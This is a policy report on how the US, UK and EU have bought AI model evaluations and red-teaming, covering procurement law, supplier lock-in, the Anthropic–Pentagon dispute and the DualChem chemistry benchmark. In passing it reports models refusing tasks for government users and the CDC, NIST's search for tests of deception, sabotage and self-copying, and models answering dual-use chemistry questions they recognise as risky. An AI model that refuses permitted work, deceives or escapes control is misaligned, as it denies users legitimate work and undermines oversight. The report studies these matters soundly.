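An agency that likes a prototype can buy it in quantity from the firm that built it, without checking whether another firm could now do better. Officials on the two weapon programs in GAO's 2025 sample that planned follow-on awards said the main benefit was skipping a second competition. They cared less about whether the award would be an OTA or a standard contract. But skipping the second competition can lock the agency into one supplier, because firms compete only once, when the project is small and nobody knows how much it will grow.

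### From a small prototype to a large award

An agency first advertises a modest project. Some capable firms never see the notice, and others decide the job is too small to pursue. The winner then spends months learning the agency's systems and adapting its product to them. If officials decide the prototype succeeded, they can order far more of it from the same firm. The law requires senior approval for large follow-on awards but doesn't limit their size relative to the prototype.

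Governments have good reason to let a company that has proved its product skip a second competition. A start-up could run out of money while it waited to compete again, and a larger rival could copy its idea and underbid it.

The Army's 2018 agreement with REAN Cloud, a Virginia cloud-computing company, shows how far an award can grow. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a ruling on a competitor's complaint, traces the purchase to January 2017, when some servers used by the US Transportation Command were damaged. The command wanted an automated way to move its old software to a commercial cloud. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) combined this need with those of two other defense organizations and advertised for less than two weeks in March. Twenty-one firms replied. Officials judged each reply against the announcement but did not compare the replies. They heard four presentations and invited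 two firms to submit proposals.

In May 2017 REAN signed a six-month prototype OTA for $2.4 million, to move up to six applications. In August the Army added work on larger blocks of the command's systems, called enclaves, which raised the total to about $9 million. On February 1, 2018, the Army signed a follow-on production OTA with a ceiling of $950 million, almost 400 times the prototype's original price. The government had estimated the cost at about $117 million, but the agreement also let other parts of the Defense Department place orders. The Army's public notice of the award listed its value as $950,000, a thousandth of the real ceiling.

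Oracle, a much larger software company, filed a protest on February 20. Nine days later, Pentagon leaders ordered the ceiling cut to $65 million and limited the agreement to the Transportation Command. GAO upheld the protest in May and recommended that the Army terminate the agreement.

The Army argued that Oracle had no right to complain because it had not answered the original announcement. GAO disagreed, because the announcement had described a different purchase, including mapping services that the command did not want. The only hint of a large award was a mention of "possible follow-on production" in a general DIU notice from 2016, which GAO considered too vague.

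GAO accepted that REAN's first project was a prototype, although it relied on commercial technology. It objected to the follow-on award for two reasons. The law allowed such an award only if the prototype agreement provided for one, and REAN's agreement did not. The law also required the firm to have completed the prototype, and REAN was still working on the enclaves. The Army replied that REAN had finished the parts intended for production, but GAO held that REAN had to complete the whole project, including work added later.

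A firm in Oracle's position would have a weaker case today, because since 2022 the Pentagon has not had to mention a possible follow-on award in its request for proposals. That change applies only to the request, so a careful official would still write the possibility into the signed agreement. The prototype must still be complete before a follow-on award, which could be a problem for a military buyer that keeps adding tests to an AI pilot and then wants to move to production before the supplier has finished them.

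### Limits on protesting an OTA

Rival firms are useful watchdogs because they know the market and have a reason to look for mistakes. Under a standard contract, they can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims. Two procurement lawyers, Solosky and McCarty (2025), explain in *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* that rivals have much less room to challenge other transaction agreements (OTAs). GAO will consider whether an agency is using an OTA for something that calls for a standard contract, but not how the agency scored the proposals or chose the winner. In 2019, GAO dismissed a protest from MD Helicopters, which claimed that the Army had wrongly refused it an agreement for a prototype reconnaissance aircraft. A federal district court in Arizona later declined to hear the case too.

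Solosky and McCarty add that a firm must protest to GAO before the award. Oracle filed its protest after the Army had signed the agreement, so this rule may be less strict than they suggest.

The Court of Federal Claims can hear a protest only if it is connected with a procurement or a proposed procurement. Judges on the court have disagreed about when an OTA meets that test. In a 2022 case, the Army wanted one prototype of a power unit for servicing helicopters and might later buy 10 more, then 150. The court agreed to hear a rejected bidder's protest because losing the prototype award also shut the bidder out of any later production. In February 2025, a judge in a case brought by Raytheon went further and called the court the "de facto forum" for OTA protests.

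Four months later, the *Telesto* ruling limited when firms can protest an OTA. According to WilmerHale's *The Telesto Decision* (2025), the judge found that the court has jurisdiction only at certain phases. A firm can challenge the original decision to use an OTA, and it can protest again once the agency decides to make a follow-on award after a successful prototype. Between those points, no court or agency will hear a protest, a gap the judge called a "jurisdictional blackout." Telesto had lost its place during the prototype phase. The judge added that Telesto's complaint would have failed anyway, because the Army had made no mistake that harmed the company.

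A court may hear a protest even when the government calls the agreement an OTA. Holland & Knight (2025) contrasts Telesto's case with that of Independent Rough Terrain Center, where the court agreed to hear the protest because the government was really using its OTA to buy specific products. The Court of Federal Claims (2025) acknowledged in *Telesto* that its jurisdiction over OTAs "remains uncertain" because the appeals court above it has not squarely decided the question.

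Suppose an AI evaluator loses a prototype competition because officials misread its method. Under *Telesto*, that mistake would fall in the blackout, when the firm cannot protest. The firm could have challenged the use of an OTA at the start, but it did not yet know it would lose. By the time the agency plans a follow-on award, the winner has a long head start. But fewer protests mean fewer delays, and officials who worry less about lawsuits may be more willing to try unfamiliar firms.

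A protest against an OTA signed by NIST would probably be even harder to win. GAO reviews whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and Oracle won because the Army had not met conditions in the Pentagon's statute. NIST's statute has no rules on competition or completed prototypes, so a rival would have fewer grounds for a protest. CAISI would need to set its own rules on these points.

### Who gets the money

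GAO found that ten vendors received $35.9 billion, or 57 percent, of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon committed through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Spending is less concentrated than that share suggests, because four of the ten manage consortia and pass most of the money on to the members.

| Recipients | Amount committed |
|---|---|
| Four consortium managers | $24.5 billion |
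| Four traditional defense contractors | $8.2 billion |
| Two nontraditional contractors (Microsoft and AstraZeneca) | $3.2 billion |
| All other vendors | $27.0 billion |

Without the managers, six firms remain in the top ten, with $11.4 billion, or 18 percent of the total. Their real share could be higher, because some may also have done work through a consortium. GAO gives no comparable figure for standard contracts, so readers can't tell from its figures whether OTAs concentrate spending more.

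Production OTAs are a smaller and more concentrated group. The 50 largest accounted for about $5.3 billion of the $6.6 billion the Pentagon committed through such agreements over the four years. This may simply reflect how few prototypes reach large-scale production.

The records behind these figures have serious gaps. Most of the 48 agreements the Pentagon reported as standard production contracts were OTAs, and only seven belonged on the list. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form they sent to contracting staff, which may have caused some of the errors. They restored the field for the next year's report.

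Records of consortium projects are better but still incomplete. GAO checked 2,431 entries from fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that 2,036, or 84 percent, named the firm that did the work. The other 395 named the consortium's manager. This happens partly because some offices record each new project as a change to the consortium's original agreement, and the government's contract database then copies the original vendor's name into the new entry. The official in charge usually knows who is doing the work, but a member of Congress searching the database could not tell from these entries.

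About 94 percent of the Pentagon's OTA money, or $59 billion, went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional contractor took part "to a significant extent." Newcomers may have received much less than that, because the whole value of an agreement counts even if a large defense firm leads the project and keeps most of the payment while a small company supplies one important component. The Pentagon does not know how the $59 billion was divided. Even if it did, the nontraditional contractors' share would not show how much went to newcomers, because that group includes Microsoft.

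Somewhat better data from four consortia show that nontraditional firms led about 50 to 60 percent of the projects awarded in fiscal years 2021 to 2023 and played a significant part in nearly all of them. This suggests that OTAs do bring in newcomers, but that newcomers lead projects much less often than the 94 percent figure implies. Congress told the Pentagon to set up, by December 2025, a way to track the number and value of awards to nontraditional firms.

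Safety institutes could avoid this problem with little effort while they still have few suppliers. An institute that buys through an intermediary could publish the name of each evaluator and how much it received. Outsiders could then check whether one firm was doing most of the testing, and whether it also worked for AI developers.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed four OTAs with AI companies, which followed a standard piece of advice for avoiding lock-in: have several suppliers. Each OTA had a $200 million ceiling, allowing up to $800 million in total spending, but the ceilings did not commit the Pentagon to spend that money, and it could favor whichever company served it best.

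One of the four was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and signed a two-year agreement in July. Intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the company had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Within eight months of the agreement, the government was trying to remove Claude from its systems in a dispute over what the military could use the model for. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute developed.

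Anthropic's usage policy for defense customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

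At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

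Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human involvement, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It said it was advising on the limits of its own product and did not want to direct military operations. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the military, which answers to elected leaders, should decide, within the law, how to use what it buys. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Officials also worried that Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment. The D.C. Circuit accepted that concern in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noting that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users.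 The court also noted that the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

The two courts reached different results, partly because they reviewed separate designations under separate laws. On August 27, the district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing its views, and that the designation under review was arbitrary. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court also found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy or access the military's copies of Claude.

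On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's political views. The government had already argued that the California ruling did not affect this designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

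On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, and the exclusion remains in effect for now. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

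The OTA probably did not cause this dispute. A standard contract for a commercial product could have come with the same usage policy, and the Pentagon could have changed its mind about that too. The case does show how much having several suppliers can help a buyer. Hegseth could threaten to leave because he had alternatives, and the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI within days. Yet the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Although the Pentagon had other companies under contract, it could not switch at once because it had already built Claude into its systems.

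Terms of use could also cause trouble for a safety institute. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An institute that tests for biological risks has to deliberately ask a model for dangerous information, so before starting it would want written permission and a version of the model suited to the test.

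### How continuity favors the incumbent

Lock-in can also arise in small, routine contracts. In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent of UK AISI, gave Avella Security a short-term contract for specialist security and help running programs at the institute. DSIT (2026) described the work as "continued provision" that needed "immediate continuity of delivery." It published a transparency notice on June 16 and an award notice on June 22.

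A rival would have struggled to compete on those terms even if DSIT had invited bids. It would have needed people who could start at once and already understood the institute's work, and those people worked for Avella. DSIT may still have got a reasonable deal, because a gap in security support could have exposed sensitive test results or delayed other projects, and a short contract limits the harm from a poor choice. But each extension gives the incumbent more experience of the institute's work, and that experience justifies the next extension.

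DSIT had already made a direct award to Avella in October 2025, worth £98,736 and lasting three months. DSIT (2025) describes that contract as a "continuation of service" under which Avella would pass on its cybersecurity expertise to a permanent member of staff. The notice does not connect this work to UK AISI, so the two awards may have had little to do with each other. Still, training a permanent employee is one of the better ways for a buyer to depend less on a supplier, and the department evidently still needed the firm.

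British law lets a department extend an existing supplier's work without competition if a new supplier's goods or services would be different or incompatible, and if this would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. Stotles, a company that tracks public contracts, quotes this ground in its listing of what appears to be the same October award, at a higher value of £164,560. The rule is sensible for a department that would otherwise have to replace a working system, but it also rewards a buyer that failed to make its systems compatible with anyone else's.

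UK AISI could face a similar choice with an evaluation supplier. If only one firm can run the institute's tests when a new model arrives, staff will have good reason to extend that firm's contract each time. To avoid this, the institute would have to prepare a second supplier in a quiet period.

### Contract terms meant to prevent lock-in

Buyers can try to protect themselves through data rights, portability, multiple suppliers and expiry dates. Each makes it easier to leave a supplier but adds costs. There is little direct evidence about how well these measures work for AI.

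Data rights determine what the government may do with material that a supplier creates or uses. Under standard contracts, the government can gain rights by paying for some or all of the development, and the kind of rights depends on how the parties developed and funded the work. Under an OTA, the parties have to negotiate these rights. For an AI evaluation, the agreement should cover the test questions, the scoring software and the full record of what the model did. An institute that receives only a final score cannot check it or compare it with another firm's results. If an evaluator won't give up control of a held-out test, one compromise would let the institute and a named second evaluator run the test but not publish or sell it.

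A legal right to the material is of little use if nobody else can run it. The buyer also needs portability, which means being able to move its data and software to another supplier without rebuilding them. The agreement could require common file formats, written instructions and a period of help for the next supplier. Before making the final payment, an institute could check portability by asking a second team to repeat one test from the delivered files. If the team gets scores very different from the original ones, the institute has found either a portability problem or a flaw in the test.

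A buyer with several suppliers can switch between them. The FAR requires American agencies to prefer awarding indefinite-delivery contracts to more than one firm as far as practicable, as GAO notes in its 2026 review of AI purchases. The Pentagon has also used OTAs to work with several suppliers. The Space Force hired four teams to develop prototypes for its FORGE missile-warning project, and the Army signed two OTAs for a new air-defense missile. Hiring two evaluators costs more than hiring one, but it lets an institute compare their results. The institute loses the advantage of having two suppliers if it gives all the later work to one firm and the other moves its staff elsewhere.

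An expiry date makes the buyer decide again whether it wants the supplier, but only if officials respect the date. REAN's six-month prototype agreement expired on November 23, 2017, and the Army added money to it a month later. Avella's contracts were also short, and DSIT hired the firm again. An expiry date helps most when the buyer has planned a competition or trained its own staff well beforehand.

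The Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, signs new prototype OTAs for each five-year generation. A contracting official told GAO that these agreements had helped attract and keep firms that would not otherwise work with the agency. But GAO worried that the agency might keep paying for new generations before earlier ones had delivered what the agency had promised.

These examples suggest that the terms can help, but not how much. The government's own AI purchases could provide better evidence. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to share what they learned through an online repository. A year later, GAO found that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it. GAO warned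 that the agencies were missing chances to learn which terms on data rights and testing worked, and all four agreed to change their policies.

The most useful records would come from contract renewals, when an agency could note whether a second firm bid, whether that firm could use the data and software from the first contract, and how long any switch took. If agencies with strong portability terms attracted more bidders or changed suppliers faster than similar agencies without them, that would be reasonable evidence that the terms were worth their cost.

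## How governments have bought model evaluations

NIST can sign other transaction agreements (OTAs), but it used the ordinary rules for smaller commercial purchases when it sought outside help testing AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. UK AISI has placed several orders through a government list of pre-approved AI suppliers. The EU AI Office held one large competition for about three years of work. Public notices show fairly well how long these purchases took to reach a contract, but much less about when the work became useful. The clearest published result, a chemistry test by Scale AI, came from a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) rather than a purchase.

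### NIST's chemical and biological tests

NIST began looking for suppliers in the fall of 2024 with a market research notice that had a deadline of November 13. It asked firms whether they could write question sets, red-team models, run tests before and after a model's release, or develop new methods. It also asked about uplift studies, which would measure how much AI helps non-experts with difficult laboratory procedures, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. A firm could offer just one of these services, but it needed experience assessing advanced AI models for chemical or biological risks. That requirement probably excluded most firms, because the field was so new.

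The first recorded order came 11 months later:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| End of market research to first notice of the purchase | November 13, 2024 – April 2, 2025 | 140 |
| First notice to request for quotations | April 2 – April 22 | 20 |
| Request to final deadline for bids | April 22 – June 17 | 56 |
| Deadline to signed agreements | June 17 – August 14 | 58 |
| Agreements to first recorded order | August 14 – October 17 | 64 |

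The longest stage, at 140 days, came before the competition started. The market research notice had relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST no longer cited that order when it posted its first notice of the purchase, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). The change of government may explain part of that time, though NIST also had to read the replies and write its requirement.

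NIST had trouble settling that requirement. It posted its request in April and gave firms until May 9 to bid. It then amended the request four times, mostly to answer firms' questions. On May 29, NIST changed the description of the work and moved the deadline to June 17. With an OTA, officials could have settled some of these points by negotiating with a few promising firms, but they would still have had to decide what they wanted.

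The notices also warned that NIST could not make an award until it obtained approvals required under a 2025 executive order on cutting government costs. NIST did not publish when it received them, so it is unclear how much of the 58-day wait after bids closed was due to the approvals, if any.

NIST took 114 days to go from the request to signed agreements. That is a little longer than the 97-day median GAO found for standalone Pentagon contracts, but much shorter than the 179 days for indefinite-delivery contracts, which are closer to what NIST was setting up. Simplified procedures don't seem to have made NIST unusually fast.

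On August 14, NIST signed basic ordering agreements with five suppliers: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements ran for one year from August 18, with options for four more, and had a total ceiling of $3 million. At that point NIST had agreed on terms but had not bought any tests.

SecureBio, which specializes in biological threats, received the first order on record. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a database entry on SecureBio's agreement, lists a $331,800 order that took effect on October 17. The other four suppliers have separate agreements, so they may have received orders too.

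The spending ceiling is low for what NIST hoped to buy. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $600,000 a year for all five suppliers, and SecureBio's order alone used more than half of one year's share. Signature Science (2025) said it would offer uplift studies under controlled laboratory conditions as well as red-teaming. Such uplift studies need volunteers, supervisors and laboratory time, so NIST could probably afford only a few under the ceiling.

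Still, the arrangement suits a buyer that can't predict its needs. NIST can send the next order to a different firm if SecureBio's work disappoints, and it can order a question set one month and a red-team exercise the next. The most important evidence in NIST's records is the speed of later orders compared with the first.

### NIST's other searches for suppliers

NIST bought tasks to test advanced models' hacking abilities by placing an order under an existing contract with small businesses for cybersecurity and privacy support. HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* shows that Analygence beat one other bidder for the order. Work started on September 1, 2025, and was due to last a year. The order could cost up to $2.1 million, of which NIST had committed $813,700.

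This one-year order could therefore cost more than two-thirds as much as the entire five-year ceiling for chemical and biological tests. NIST avoided an open competition by limiting bids to small businesses that already held the support contract, but a firm can be good at cybersecurity support without knowing how to get the best performance out of an AI model. NIST was also paying for hours of labor. That makes sense when nobody knows how long a good task will take to build, but the government pays more if the work goes slowly.

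A third search seems to have gone less smoothly. On March 5, 2025, NIST (2025) asked for firms that could test how well models write software and carry out AI research. It also wanted tests of whether a model could sabotage such work, deceive its users or copy itself out of the developer's control. Firms had ten days to reply, in up to 15 pages. That September, NIST included software engineering and AI research again in a much broader notice, its *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025). The March search may not have produced a contract, or NIST may have wanted more material on the same subjects.

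The September notice covered materials that NIST's own staff could use in tests. The supplier would write datasets, label existing ones (including records of what AI agents had done) and translate text between any two of about 20 languages, from Yoruba to several dialects of Arabic. Buying only the materials lets the government control the testing method, which makes it easier to change suppliers later. But NIST was looking for firms that could provide all three services, and a small group of virologists who could write excellent questions would be unlikely to have Swahili translators on staff. The chemical and biological notice suited specialists better because it let firms offer a single service.

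NIST asked firms how it could make the requirement more competitive and whether they already sold these services through an existing federal contract. If enough of them did, NIST could place an order under such a contract and skip much of the process that had taken so long for chemistry and biology.

### The EU AI Office's six lots

In the spring of 2025, the EU AI Office announced that it would soon seek outside help with AI safety. It published the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on July 10, with bids due by August 25. The notice put the tender's value at €9.33 million, up from the €9.08 million announced in the spring. Work on at least one of the six lots began in January 2026, about six months after the notice and four to five months after the deadline.

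According to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the lot for loss of control were each worth €1.8 million, and the lot for offensive hacking was worth €2 million.

The AI safety research group FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the first of these. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists the group's partners as SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI risk modeling. Three subcontractors will contribute threat modeling, weapons expertise and test engineering. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the lot for harmful manipulation.

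The consulting firm Technopolis won the lot for sociotechnical risks. In *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), Technopolis lists collaborators including the Dutch research organization TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project is due to run until the end of 2028.

Neither announcement gives a date for the first finished test, but the list of tasks suggests that the Office will get some things much earlier than others. The five risk lots start with workshops on how a model could cause harm and what level of ability would be worrying. The suppliers can also adapt existing tests, and SecureBio (2026) plans to bring in its Virology Capabilities Test. New tests will take longer, because SecureBio also has to check their quality and measure how human experts score on them.

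An existing test is quick to deliver, but AI developers may have seen it and trained their models on similar questions. The European Commission therefore also asked for new tools that would be private to it. Buying both seems sensible for an agency that needs some results early and may later have to defend its findings against a company.

The "ad hoc and on demand" services in the risk lots, which include red-teaming and uplift studies, may be the part of the tender that most helps the Office act quickly. If a worrying model comes out in 2027, the Office can turn to a supplier already under contract. It will have held the months-long competition in 2025, before it knew which model it would need to test.

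That only works for risks the Office anticipated. A new kind of danger might not fit any of the five risk lots, and the money in each lot limits how many large studies the Office can order. The European Commission already seems to want more than the tender provides. In 2026 it announced a further call to set up an EU capacity for evaluating AI. It expects that capacity, which would cover cybersecurity, to be operating in 2027. The tender's hacking lot partly overlaps with this call.

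The Office is buying its testing software separately, in the sixth lot, so a supplier in one of the risk lots doesn't control the software its rivals' tests run on. But someone has to make the tests work with that software, and with six lots that job could easily fall to the Office's own staff.

The suppliers started work before the Office could make full use of them. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that companies would not have to give the Office access to models until its full powers took effect in August 2026. Until then, the suppliers could design tests and try them on publicly available models. If the Office had waited for those powers before advertising for suppliers, a similar timetable would have delayed the start of work until early 2027.

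### Britain's orders from a pre-approved list

UK AISI's orders through the government's dynamic purchasing system for AI went from bids to contract much faster.

In the fall of 2024, the institute sought a contractor to run a fund that would pay outsiders to write evaluations. Bids closed on October 9. Twelve days later the institute awarded the contract to Smarter Society, which started work the same day. DSIT (2025), the parent department, listed a maximum value of £5.3 million and an award of £2.3 million. The contract ended on March 31, 2025.

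UK AISI said it wanted to "massively increase" its number of evaluations. Using an intermediary made that easier, because the institute needed only one contract, with Smarter Society, which could deal with the individual evaluators. The notice does not show how the £2.3 million was split between evaluators and the fee for running the fund, or how many evaluations the fund produced, so outsiders cannot tell whether the price was good. Many weak tests might also be worse than a few sound ones, because staff would have to maintain and interpret them all.

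DSIT published the notice on October 9, 2025, almost a year after work began and six months after the contract ended. By then a rival or a member of Parliament could do little about the contract. A public list of funded evaluators would have been more useful, and the department could have published it while the fund was still running.

The institute's largest evaluation contract among these notices went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organization, on July 1, 2025. It covers research and tests on hacking and on models' ability to act on their own. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists its value as £5 million. Eighteen bidders competed, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 70 percent of the score, price for 20 percent, and social value for 10 percent.

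The notice classifies the purchase as an award without a call for competition, even though suppliers on the list competed for it, because DSIT did not advertise it in the usual way. DSIT published the notice within two days but left out the deadline for bids, so the time from bid to contract is unknown. The notice gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million, half the final value, with no reason for the increase. The institute may have decided it needed more work done, or bids may have been much higher than it expected.

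A third order, from UK AISI, was for methods of spotting and monitoring the risks of using advanced AI in critical infrastructure. Bids closed on December 5, 2025, RAND Europe won on December 19, and the six-month contract began on January 5, 2026. DSIT (2026) published the details on January 29 and recorded the price as £348,959. Because RAND was hired to develop methods, the contract shows how fast the institute can commission research, but not how fast it can get a new model tested.

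UK AISI has also used slower and simpler routes. It bought a chemistry benchmark, *LLM Benchmarking (Chem)*, through a full open procedure advertised in 2024. In August 2025 it hired Prolific, which recruits people for research, after receiving two bids for *Human Participant Recruitment and Platform Support*. That contract gives the institute a ready supply of participants for studies it can design itself, much as NIST's search for datasets would give NIST material for its own tests.

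In October 2025 the department hired SaferAI, the Paris-based member of FAR.AI's consortium, to review the institute's methods of assessing risk. It awarded the £63,542.92 contract without competition. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) gives "absence of competition for technical reasons" as the legal ground and offers no further explanation. This claim is surprising, since other organizations also work on AI risk methods, including SaferAI's partners in the EU consortium. But a competition could have taken a good deal of staff time for such a small contract, and it is good for an institute to pay an outsider to criticize its methods.

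### The Scale AI agreement and DualChem

In February 2025, the US center and Scale AI announced that they would develop tests together under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). They published their first benchmark, DualChem, about 20 months later, on October 28, 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how they built it and what they found.

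DualChem has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses realistic questions that could come from an honest chemist or from someone planning to hurt people, since the same process can make a useful or a dangerous substance.

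Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent right. The models often rated a question's danger differently than the experts did. Even when a model recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, found this last result the most surprising. She had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but found no such pattern. This is more worrying than the high rate of answers alone, because many of these questions have legitimate uses and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. It suggests that developers can't rely on a model's ability to recognize danger as a safeguard, because the model may answer anyway.

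The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because they don't directly measure what Scale wanted to learn, which is how much a novice could gain from a model. A model that is right half the time could help a novice who can spot its mistakes but mislead one who can't. Measuring that gain, or uplift, would take a study of the kind NIST asked for in its chemical and biological purchase. DualChem could therefore serve as a cheap first check, followed by uplift studies of the models that do best on it.

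Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the data are held out, which should help DualChem last. But models improved so fast in 2026 that the top score, 67 percent, may soon approach 100. The comparison between risk and refusal could stay useful even after models can answer nearly every question.

NIST did not have to hold a competition to work with Scale, so none of the 20 months was spent on one. The partners had to choose a subject, write and check hundreds of questions, and run the models, while the center changed its name twice and its mission once. Officials may also have seen results well before October 2026. A faster contract would not have saved much time here, because the agreement was already in place when the 20 months began.

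### From bid to working supplier

Four of the purchases have dates that allow a rough comparison of speed:

| Purchase | Bids due | Work begins | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK evaluation fund | October 9, 2024 | October 21, 2024 | 12 days |
| UK critical-infrastructure research | December 5, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 31 days |
| NIST chemical and biological tests | June 17, 2025 | October 17, 2025 (first recorded order) | 122 days |
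| EU sociotechnical lot | August 25, 2025 | January 2026 | 4–5 months |

The British advantage is real but smaller than it looks. The table leaves out the time officials spent writing their requirements, which for NIST was probably longer than anything in the table. It also leaves out screening suppliers for the British list, which another part of government had done earlier. NIST and the EU AI Office were setting up new arrangements that could last five and three years respectively, so their later orders would be a fairer comparison with the British ones.

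The British orders show that a government can choose among competing suppliers in about two weeks, and UK AISI did so without an exemption from procurement law or a direct award. The Rethink Priorities contract drew eighteen bids, which suggests that buying from a list of suppliers doesn't have to mean weak competition, at least for a contract worth millions of pounds. NIST's cybersecurity order, which was open only to firms that already held one of its contracts, drew two bids.

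Even the 12-day British purchase would have taken more than a third of a 30-day American review, and Smarter Society would then have had to find the evaluators. The EU's on-demand services and NIST's ordering agreements are more promising, though NIST placed its first recorded order two months after signing the agreements.

### Prices, repeat suppliers and gaps in the record

It is almost impossible to tell whether these purchases were wasteful, because the notices give prices but don't describe what the suppliers delivered. The number of bids offers some reassurance that the Rethink Priorities contract wasn't wasteful, but very little about SaferAI's, which drew one bid. The government spent staff time on DualChem but paid Scale nothing, so the direct cost was probably low. But Scale could still benefit from working for free, because DualChem would give it a head start over rivals if the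 government decided to pay for similar tests in other subjects, which Fenkell said Scale could build "over and over again".

The same organizations often do this work. SecureBio works for both NIST and the EU AI Office, and SaferAI for both UK AISI and the EU. FAR.AI is involved in two of the EU's lots. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare its first code of practice for AI developers before it won the contract to build tools for enforcing the AI Act. These organizations may be the best available, and a supplier that has built a good biology test for one government can save another a lot of time and money.

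Sharing a supplier also carries risks. If SecureBio's tests all missed the same kind of dangerous ability, the American and European results would both be wrong, and officials might take their agreement as confirmation. The governments could guard against this by having a second supplier design its own test for the most serious risks. NIST could ask one of the four other firms it has under agreement. A small supplier could also run short of staff if both governments wanted a major new model tested in the same month.

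The records of these purchases are public but hard to use for oversight. One of UK AISI's early purchases was for biology tests in which models can use software tools, and DSIT (2024) titled the notice "235084." The notice for SaferAI's review is titled "Justification," and the Rethink Priorities notice makes a competition with 18 bidders look like a direct award. Anyone searching for the government's spending on AI evaluations would probably miss the first two and misread the third. These look like careless form entries, which the department could easily fix.

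The notices also omit more important information. They don't give the dates when officials first needed the work or when they received something they could use, so the wait for a useful result can't be calculated for any of these contracts. They also leave out which models the suppliers tested, who owns the questions and scoring software, and whether a supplier earns money from the AI developers whose models it is judging.

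Institutes have good reason to keep some of this confidential. For example, a developer may share an unreleased model only on condition that nobody mentions it. Delivery dates and suppliers' other clients are less sensitive, and an institute could publish both when a contract ends without revealing any test questions.

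## How governments have bought red-teaming

A government ordering an evaluation can say how many questions it wants and on which subjects, but it can't order red-teaming that way because nobody knows what the attackers will find until they start. Ordinary security testing is easier to specify. For example, DSIT records a £150,000 contract for testing up to 20 applications a year at UK AISI, as needed, to the CHECK standard. AI red-teaming has no settled standard for a complete job, so a buyer has to pay for a team's time, offer prizes, pay a bounty for each reported weakness, or fund a research project.

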